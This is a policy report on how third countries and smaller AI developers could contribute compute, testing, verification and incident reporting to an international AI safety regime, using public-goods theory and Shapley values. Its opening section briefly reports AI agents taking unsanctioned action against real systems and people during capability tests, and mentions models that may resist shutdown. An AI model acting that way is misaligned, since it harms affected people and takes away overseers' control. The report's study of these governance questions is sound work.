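# Smaller AI Developers and Third Countries as Contributors to a Shared AI Safety Regime

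## The parties and the tasks of an AI safety regime

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared practices by which several states and firms try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most writers on the subject are concerned about general-purpose models, which can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These models may help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or attack computer systems, and they may resist correction or shutdown. Developers and governments already see some misbehaviour in tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts from July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government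 body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts.

Companies in two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI models, but people everywhere use them and bear the risks. That is why there is interest in what other companies and countries could do to help keep the models safe.

### The parties

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples. The threshold is partly a convention. A 2025 California statute sets it at 10^26 computing operations in training, and Schwab and colleagues adopt the same figure. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it on estimated training compute, although both train and release their own general-purpose models. This report counts both as smaller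 developers, along with the many firms that adapt other companies' models or make tools for them.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). A smaller developer can therefore have a model that warrants concern or that others can learn from.

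Third countries are all states except the United States and China, which host the leading developers. The European Union makes binding AI law for its members, so it usually appears in the literature as a party in its own right.

### How concentrated development is

*Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity is in the United States and China. It also counts 73 cutting-edge models from those two countries in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

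The first figure agrees with data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models. As of May 2025, it placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI processors) in the United States and 15 percent in China. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, dated 27 October 2026, uses customs records. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The difference between this combined share of about 82 percent and the earlier 90 percent does not indicate a decline, because the earlier figure measures clusters and the newer one tracks chip shipments.

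Ownership of AI compute is more lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all the compute China has.

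None of this shows who uses a given machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of these systems remotely, through cloud services. For example, the Emirati company G42 is to build and run the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi in partnership with several US companies. A third country may host a great deal of hardware but have little say over what runs on it.

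For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, based on Epoch AI's database as of 12 February 2026. The totals grow because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. By September 2026, South Korea's science ministry was reporting 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for the same year, figures that appear in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings. Both counts slightly overstate third countries' standing, because a model counts for a country if even one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, and because notable models need not be at the frontier. Brookings considers the Korean models impressive for their budgets but below the best American and Chinese systems.

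### Middle powers

Many third countries describe themselves as middle powers, but scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means. Some define it by material and military strength, some by regional influence or conduct in multilateral bodies, and some by how a state's own diplomats present it. Writers on AI governance use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. ECFR names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

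Schwab and colleagues, in a study for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, define an AI middle power by its position rather than its wealth. Such a country hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model's creation, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how others deploy the model. They think wealth is the wrong test because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding developer duties in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

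This definition suits a study of laws, but it is broad, covering countries from France, which has the highest score on the paper's composite measure of national weight (8.15), to Kenya, which has the lowest (3.42). Wealth and skill matter when asking what a state can supply, because a state cannot lend processors or testers it does not have. A more useful definition here is a third country with enough wealth, skill or position in the supply chain to affect international outcomes.

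The twenty jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU. The researchers coded 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting from 101 laws, codes, guidelines, bills and strategies that these jurisdictions had produced by 30 July 2026. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five (the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil) have more than one in each. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, has none.

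Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, but only twelve are binding, and none of those twelve places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. They are all in statutes on online safety and on crime and policing. The sample's 127 prohibitions also omit most of the gravest dangers. Ninety forbid a particular use of AI and 24 forbid a capability, but only one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive cyber capability.

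These numbers have some limitations. The researchers built their coding scheme partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well, and they left out defence and national security. They also coded texts rather than behaviour. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan, with no binding provision, may compel companies more in practice than its row in the data suggests.

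The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument the study takes as its sceptical case, believes that middle powers can do little to constrain frontier development through domestic law. The US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter, and enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. He argues that middle powers should instead govern how AI models are deployed. Most of what the twenty states have adopted already does this, through procurement rules, platform rules and financial supervision. Schwab and colleagues regard this approach as a distinct design rather than a failed attempt at something else. They concede that these states, acting individually, cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but they think the states could build the operational machinery around such agreements.

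### The tasks

A safety regime has six main tasks: setting standards, testing models, reporting incidents, doing safety research, verifying promises and responding to emergencies. As of December 2026, testing and research are well under way, standards and incident reporting exist in parts of the world, and verification and emergency response are still mostly fragmentary. No single organisation is in charge, and the current regime is a patchwork of national laws, voluntary pledges and technical networks. The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, covers AI systems in general and contains nothing specific to general-purpose models. Even within the United States, Stanford HAI notes, federal policy has shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills. The most complete count of rules elsewhere stops at the end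 of July, so laws from the autumn could change some details below.

Setting standards means deciding what a developer must do and what counts as having done it. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers of general-purpose models to assess systemic risk, and they set different size thresholds for the models covered. The EU's most detailed requirements are in a Code of Practice that binds only its signatories. Wording varies so much across jurisdictions that four texts address the same danger, loss of control over a system, in unrelated ways. An Emirati ethics text rules out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people; New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a kill switch; India wants human approval for critical actions; and the EU code commits a developer not to proceed. Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions calling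 for safety tests set neither a benchmark nor a threshold for failure.

More institutions work on testing than on any other task. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body for evaluating models, often called an AI safety institute, and ten such bodies worldwide belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models before release by arrangement with the developers, though evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and lasts only days. Testers mostly lack authority. The UK institute sees only the models that companies choose to submit, and of the eleven public bodies only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require self-assessment and six are binding. The study is slightly inconsistent about how many of those six apply to a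 model's developer. Its abstract attributes such a duty only to the EU, while its detailed count also includes Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act.

A duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. In the other ten, only three provisions combine a deadline with a consequence, two from the EU and one from the body that administers Brazil's courts. In these jurisdictions, no developer outside the EU's reach has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Some states route reports through older channels. India, for example, requires certain AI-assisted attacks to be reported to its computer emergency response team within six hours. Reusing existing channels is quick and cheap, but they keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage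 or suspicious payment may never be reported through them.

Safety research needs no legal mandate, and developers, universities and government institutes all do it. The obstacle is outsiders' limited access to information about the models. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 without the training code, and for several of the largest models they no longer disclose the size of the model or its training data. This makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. AI researchers and developers are spread more widely than hardware, and Stanford HAI finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head.

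Verification means checking whether a company or state has kept its word, for instance a promise to train nothing above an agreed size, whereas testing measures what a model can do. Researchers are developing hardware-based and cryptographic methods that would confirm how much computing went into a training run without exposing the model. None of the 101 instruments in the sample requires anyone to use them. More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach, and most of the rest leave detection to the company or agency bound by the rule.

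Emergency response is the least developed of the six tasks. The European AI Office can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU market. But no one in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for combining reports from different developers, so a fault in several models at once might go unrecognised for some time. The power to stop a model everywhere seems to lie with the government of the country where its developer is based. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the US government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. The directive was issued under trade law, and no third country had any part in it.

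### Contribution and leverage

A contribution is something that a party supplies to the regime. Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. A state makes a contribution if it lends five experienced testers to a foreign safety institute in the weeks before a major release, because the institute can run more tests in the time it has without anyone being forced to concede anything. A state uses leverage if it threatens to stop chip exports unless a developer opens its laboratories to inspectors. Any gain in safety then comes from the developer's change of conduct, since the chips themselves don't improve safety.

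States commonly use leverage in AI policy, including the leading ones. In 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. Some third countries also have strong leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and other products that American technology companies depend on. Brookings nonetheless advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It warns that even a carefully framed joint effort by middle powers might lead Washington to put conditions on advanced processors or tighten the terms of cloud contracts.

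A state can use the same asset as a contribution or as leverage. The state with the five testers could threaten to withdraw them, but the threat would work only if the institute could not find others. Testers of that quality may be scarce, but they are easier to replace than a supply of high-bandwidth memory.

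## How to judge what a contribution is worth

Five borrowed testers are worth more to an institute with ten of its own than to one with two hundred. Their worth also depends on how different parties' efforts combine to improve safety. Economists have studied this for public goods, such as clean air, which nobody can be shut out of and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The basic measure is marginal value, the difference one contribution makes to the result given what everyone else supplies. This is separate from what the supplier earns, which can be close to nothing even for a service everybody needs.

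### Three ways in which efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each party provides. In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules. The level of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only up to its lowest point. The level of a best-shot good depends on the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best one that any of them finds.

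Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applied the same types to relations between states. His *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter on each, under the names single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. In a review of the book, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) describes them as a spectrum, from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. A missile system to divert an asteroid is at one end and the eradication of polio is at the other. Slowing climate change is in the middle, because it needs most large countries but can succeed without small countries such as Monaco and Montenegro.

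Suppose five parties supply 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1 units of some safety effort. The sum is 21, the best shot is 9 and the weakest link is 1. The table shows the result when one party adds a unit.

| Who adds one unit | Sum | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| The party supplying 1 | 22 | 9 | 2 |
| The party supplying 3 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| The party supplying 9 | 22 | 10 | 1 |

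In a sum, an extra unit from the smallest party counts as much as one from anyone else. In a weakest-link good, that unit doubles the result, but a second one would add nothing because another party is also at 2. In a best-shot good, the smallest party would have to go from 1 unit to 10 to raise the result by one, so it would do better to give its spare unit to the leader.

Withdrawals work differently from additions. In the best-shot case, if the leader withdraws, the result falls from 9 to 6, the runner-up's contribution, so the leader's nine units have a marginal value of 3. In the weakest-link case, the result falls to zero if any party stops contributing, whether it was supplying one unit or nine.

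Many real goods lie between these types. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the earlier paper, gives a formula for the range between a sum and a weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest (x₁) to largest (xₙ), give each a weight, and add them up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, only the smallest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link case. Weights that fall gradually describe a good for which the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the five parties produce about 4.1 units. An extra unit from the smallest contributor then adds a full unit to the total, while one from the largest adds a sixteenth.

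The rule also affects how much the parties are willing to give. Suppose two parties, A and B, contribute to a weakest-link good. A would never supply more than 4 units, however much B supplied, while B would go up to 7. Neither gains by exceeding the other, so both supply 4. B would prefer a higher level, but it would have to give A a reason to supply more. Best-shot goods give each party more reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with subjects who made their choices in turn. As the theory predicts, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

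A country may be willing to contribute but lack the means. Eradicating smallpox, a weakest-link good, cost about $100 million over ten years beyond the cost of controlling the disease, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. It still nearly failed, as Barrett recounts in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and the programme's resources were barely adequate. When the weakest party lacks the means, another country's most valuable contribution may be to help it.

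A different complication with sums is that one party's effort may change what the others do. When some countries cut pollution, they raise costs for their own industry, and production can move to countries that then pollute more. If the smallest of the five parties added a unit and the largest responded by cutting half a unit, the total would rise to 21.5 rather than 22. The table holds everyone else's supply fixed, so it overstates what the extra unit achieves in such a case.

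### The tasks of a safety regime by type

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) tentatively classifies research breakthroughs as best shots, basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest links, and developing assessment standards as an aggregate effort. The six tasks of a safety regime fit the same three types, although several include work of more than one.

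Safety research is the clearest best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to make a model robust against misuse, others can adopt it, and a second laboratory that finds a worse way adds little. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the country with the most to gain from such a breakthrough will probably pay for it alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as happened with the polio vaccines developed in the United States. If only the combined benefits exceed the cost, countries have to pool their money, as European states did for the CERN particle physics laboratory. Vaccines for tropical diseases often meet neither condition among rich countries, and research on them has suffered. By analogy, outsiders probably add least to safety research that a frontier developer needs for its own products, and may add most where the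 leading developers have little to gain.

Some research advances through many modest contributions, as people learn by doing, rather than through a single breakthrough. A breakthrough may also fail to spread. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better methods for understanding a model's internal workings could help with oversight but also make riskier applications possible. A state may keep such methods from its rivals, in which case the breakthrough protects fewer people.

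Verification is mostly a weakest-link good. If five states promise not to train models above an agreed size, thorough inspection in four doesn't make up for a hidden training run in the fifth. But this applies only to countries that have the hardware or can get remote access to it. Most AI compute is in the United States and China, so inspectors would learn little from visiting a country without a large cluster. Inventing inspection methods is a best-shot task, so a country with no data centres worth inspecting could still contribute a great deal if its engineers came up with a better method.

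Contributions to testing add up as long as the testers do different things, such as checking for different dangers or working in different languages. If five institutes run the same test on the same model, the best of them supplies most of the knowledge and the other four mainly confirm it, which has some value when the parties don't trust each other's results. Testing also has a weakest-link element, because thorough tests of nine models provide little information about a tenth that nobody has examined.

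Incident reports also add up when the aim is to find patterns, because a fault that looks like an accident in one country may look systematic once five have reported it. But for early warning, a single country that doesn't report can be the weakest link. In 2003 the Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, and other countries lost the chance to protect themselves before it spread. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

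Setting standards is harder to classify. Each country gains when others use the same standard, which supports treating standard-setting as an aggregate effort. But Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their work to places with lighter rules. A lenient country can then undo some of what the strict ones achieve. However, moving a frontier laboratory is expensive, and the new location would need chips and power. Falling weights therefore seem to describe standards better than a pure weakest link does.

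How many countries must act in an emergency depends on the kind of model. If a developer runs a model only on its own servers, one order from its home government can stop it everywhere, as happened to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The response is then a best-shot good, because one capable authority is enough. Stopping an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would require action wherever people hold copies, so the response would be only as effective as that of the least vigilant country. A repair that everyone could install would again be a best-shot good.

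### The value of a service and the price of its supplier

A contributor can ask for something in return if it can withhold its contribution and the recipient can't easily get it elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the critical inputs to safety work, such as compute, research money and specialist staff, are scarce and easy to withhold. The resulting knowledge tends to spread. A country can therefore ask for something in return for lending processors, but it will struggle to get anything for a finding it has already published.

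Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups share what they gain by working together, has tools for judging what a contribution is worth. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the Shapley value and the core as two of the field's most central concepts. A party's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. Lloyd Shapley introduced the concept in 1953, and *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as the party's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls it an evaluation of a player's prospects before the game begins. The core consists of the divisions of the gains that no subgroup can improve on by leaving and making its own deal.

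Suppose two leading states, A and B, would together gain 12 from an agreement to limit some dangerous kind of training. Neither trusts the other's inspectors, so the agreement needs a neutral verifier. At first only one country, V, can do the job, and for simplicity the inspections cost it nothing. Any group that lacks A, B or V gains nothing.

If three parties have an agreement worth 12 that collapses when any one of them leaves, each has a marginal value of 12. They can't all receive 12, because that would take 36 and there is only 12 to divide. In lecture slides on the Shapley value, Tefagh uses a game of this kind to explain why some system of weights is necessary. The three parties can join in six possible orders. Whoever joins last adds the whole 12, and the other two add nothing. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 12 × 2/6, or 4.

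The core is much less definite in this case. No single party or pair can produce anything without the rest, so no subgroup can do better by leaving, and the core includes every division of the 12 that gives no party a negative amount. V could receive all of the 12 or none, depending on how well it bargains.

Suppose that a second country, W, could do the same job equally well. The four parties can join in 24 orders. V adds 12 only if A and B have already joined and W has not, which happens in two orders (A, B, V, W and B, A, V, W). V's Shapley value is therefore 12 × 2/24, or 1, and W's is the same. The leading states, A and B, are in identical positions, so they each receive 5 of the remaining 10.

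In the core, the verifiers now get nothing. A, B and V can produce 12 without W, so they will reject any division that gives them less than 12 in total, which leaves zero for W. The same argument with A, B and W leaves zero for V. A and B share the 12, but the core doesn't determine how they split it. The Shapley division of 5, 5, 1 and 1 is not in the core, because it gives A, B and V only 11 in total, and they could produce 12 without W.

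| | One verifier | Two verifiers | Three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the agreement | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Marginal value of one verifier, given the others | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each verifier | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each leading state | 4 | 5 | 5.4 |
| What each verifier can get in the core | 0 to 12 | 0 | 0 |

The agreement needs a verifier equally in every column, but once there are two, it doesn't need any particular one. A useful contributor may therefore be poorly rewarded. If inspections did cost something, competition would push the payment down towards that cost, and the verifier would keep none of the gain.

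The result is less harsh when the suppliers differ. Suppose that A and B trust W less than they trust V, so that an agreement with W as the verifier would be worth only 8. In the core W still gets nothing, because the others can produce the full 12 without it. But A, B and W can produce only 8 without V, so V can now get anything up to 4, the value it adds over the next candidate. A country hoping to earn something as a verifier would do well to offer something others can't easily match, such as a long record of neutrality or inspectors with rare skills.

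The verifiers V and W could also agree to negotiate as one. They would then be in the same position as the single verifier, with a joint Shapley value of 4 instead of 2 and a chance of getting more by bargaining hard. This gain would come from their leverage and would not make anyone safer.

A spare verifier also has some value that the model leaves out, because the first may be unable to finish the inspections. Suppose V and W each have an 80 percent chance of completing them, and their failures are unrelated. With V alone, the expected gain is 9.6. With W in reserve, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent and the expected gain rises to 11.52, so W's marginal value is 1.92 rather than zero. That could justify paying W a retainer even if it never carries out an inspection.

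### When the model's assumptions fail

The example makes three assumptions that aren't quite true of AI safety: that the parties can measure and divide the gain, that they can make binding deals, and that the verifiers don't themselves benefit from the agreement.

Economists could measure the gain from eradicating smallpox by counting the cost of vaccinations that no country needed any more. The gain from an AI agreement is harder to measure because the agreement would mostly reduce the chance of events that have never happened. The single verifier's fair share is still a third, but if the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 30, that share could be anywhere from 1 to 10. The parties may even disagree about whether there is a gain. Anomaly criticises Barrett for counting a ban on genetic enhancement as a public good when many people may have no view on it, and distinguishes outcomes that people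 collectively desire from those that are desirable according to some moral theory. Blomquist and colleagues report a similar difficulty with AI, since developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their growth. A country that expects to lose from an agreement will want compensation before it contributes anything.

Dividing the gain is also a problem because A and B can't transfer part of their own security. They would have to compensate a verifier with something else, such as money, access to models or better terms of trade. The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, are a precedent. They compensated developing countries for the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, so that joining would leave them no worse off, but gave them no share of the rich countries' gain. This division is closer to the core with two verifiers than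 to the Shapley value. If A and B could offer nothing in return and inspections were expensive, even an irreplaceable verifier might refuse, and the whole 12 would be lost.

The assumption that deals are binding fails because no world government enforces promises between states. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods concludes that arrangements between states must therefore be self-enforcing. A threat to punish a defector works only if the others would be better off carrying it out. Once V has finished its inspections, A and B have what they wanted and could decline to pay. V is safer if they will need inspections again next year, because it can stop work if they don't pay. A country that hands over a finished testing tool has no such protection and would be wise to ask for payment in advance. The lack of enforcement also weakens the verifiers' pact, since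 V and W would each be tempted to undercut the other. It could also reduce the 12 itself, because an inspector who discovers a breach achieves little if nobody acts on the report.

The last assumption probably matters most for third countries, which would also be safer if the leading states kept a sensible agreement. Suppose V is the only verifier and the agreement is worth 2 to V, as well as 12 to A and B together. The total is now 14, and each party's Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7. V gets 2 of this from the agreement itself, so A and B owe it only about 2.7 instead of 4. A hard bargainer might offer nothing, knowing that V would rather verify without payment than see the agreement fail.

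With two verifiers, W would gain 2 from an agreement that V made possible, even if W stayed out. What W can get on its own then depends on what the others do, and the standard Shapley value does not account for this dependence. *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2007) extends the theory to these cases and derives upper and lower bounds on a party's payoff instead of a single number.

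The inspections may also never get done. If they cost 1, each verifier would carry them out if it had to, for a net gain of 1, but would rather let the other do so and gain 2. Military allies face the same temptation over defence costs. If V and W both wait, the agreement fails. A and B could end the wait by paying the 1 themselves, which is small next to the 12 they stand to gain.

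## Compute: lending processing power for safety work

Compute is the easiest contribution to count, usually in GPU-hours (one AI processor running for one hour). Safety work uses it in three main ways: evaluators test models, researchers experiment on models they can study freely, and inspectors could repeat part of a developer's computations to check its claims. These uses differ greatly in how much compute they need and how much secret material they expose to the lender.

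### Running evaluations

Outside evaluators usually test a closed model on servers that the developer controls, rather than on their own machines. They send the model tasks and pay for the text it reads and writes, so their bill is in dollars rather than GPU-hours.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. A full run should therefore have cost at most $20,400 per model. The run of GPT-6 Astra, the only model to resolve any of the conjectures, cost more because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the researchers metered it at an older model's rates. The attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572 each, which implies about $37,000 for the run. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised total spending above $220,000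 and the number of resolved conjectures from two to five. A spending cap makes a test affordable and fair between models, but the results can understate what a model can do with a larger budget.

Although mathematics is not a safety test, tests for dangerous capabilities also give models long tasks. Shorter tasks are much cheaper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. At the high end, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one frontier model on the GAIA benchmark cost up to $2,829.

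These figures go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, a test that costs $20,000 today would cost $60,000 to $360,000 in a year. The paper also found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The best model still costs more to run because each new record-holder tends to be larger and to reason at greater length, which more than offsets the fall in the price of each word. An evaluator who must test the newest model faces the rising cost. The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

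The developer's secrets stay with the developer in this arrangement, but the evaluator's questions pass through the developer's servers, and those questions may themselves be sensitive, for instance if they concern pathogens. A third country can support such work, mostly by paying for it. Its own processors are useful for testing open-weight models and for hosting the isolated computers on which AI agents carry out their tasks.

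### Research on open models

Safety research on open-weight models can be done with little compute. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used 153 GPU-hours in total on eight several-year-old Nvidia A100s. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) lists training runs and groups of runs that each took 1 to 30 GPU-hours on a single GPU, using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

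Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, takes more computing power. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) used about 10,000 GPU-hours with models of only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The published experiments used 6,500 of these, and the rest went to pilots, setup and runs left out of the paper. This was not a safety study, but safety research using the same methods would presumably need similar amounts.

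Typical projects therefore need about a hundred to ten thousand GPU-hours, which would cost $300 to $30,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Little of the material is secret, since anyone can download the models, but a lender might want rules about harmful test questions and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Any country with a modest cluster can provide the compute for these projects.

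### Repeating a developer's computations

The third use is still mostly an idea. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's statute. During the run, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives an inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that the developer can't alter the copies later. The inspector picks some intervals at random, loads the copy saved at the start of each, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares the result with the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 60 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60).

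An Nvidia H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second. If it sustains 40 percent of that, the run takes about 70 million GPU-hours. If the run is divided into 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them as checks takes 0.6 percent of that time, or about 420,000 GPU-hours. That is dozens of times more than a large academic project needs, but a national supercomputer could supply that much.

Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle than cost. The inspector needs the model's parameters, training data and code, which frontier developers guard most closely. Few developers would send them to a foreign public machine, so a lender would probably have to install its processors at a secure site that the developer accepts. The inspector would also need the same type of chip as the developer, because different processors round numbers slightly differently. A successful check only confirms a run that the developer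 has declared and can't reveal a second run somewhere else.

### Public machines and the largest private cluster

Germany's Jupiter, one of the largest public systems in any third country, has 24,000 GPUs, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, the data centre in Tennessee that SpaceX now owns, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. That would make it nearly 60 times as large as Jupiter.

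The 1.4 million is a projection, but it fits the trend. The largest site had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. Which site ranks first depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site ahead in November, at about 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946.

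Europe is building more computing capacity, with five "gigafactories" of over 100,000 AI chips each expected by 2027, according to the essay on the OECD site. One gigafactory would have about 7 percent of the projected capacity of Colossus 2, and at the current pace the record would more than triple in a year.

Safety work and frontier training use very different amounts of compute, as the table shows in GPU-hours. The chips differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

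| Work or machine | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| *Margin Dynamics*, whole project | 153 |
| *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration*, whole project | 10,000 |
| Repeating 0.6 percent of a 10^26-operation training run | 420,000 |
| 1 percent of Jupiter for a year | 2.1 million |
| The whole 10^26-operation run | 70 million |
| All of Jupiter for a year | 210 million |
| Colossus 2 for a year, at its projected size | 12 billion |

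One percent of Jupiter's computing capacity would support about 200 projects a year, each using 10,000 GPU-hours. A third country that can't come close to training a frontier model could still supply a large share of the compute that independent safety researchers use.

### Who lends compute now

The best-documented scheme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute set up in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with more than £15 million. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that it would offer £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. At the assumed $3 per GPU-hour, those credits would buy a little over two million GPU-hours, about 1 percent of what Jupiter provides in a year.

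By February 2026, total funding had reached £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 60 succeeded. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients may also get cloud credits, credits for using closed models and advice from the institute's own researchers. The funders include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million in cash. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said frontier developers are best placed to do research requiring large-scale computing, but that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans.

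Britain's role in the Alignment Project is mainly to raise money and choose projects, while an American company supplies the cloud credits. The February announcement promised a new round in the summer, but by August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

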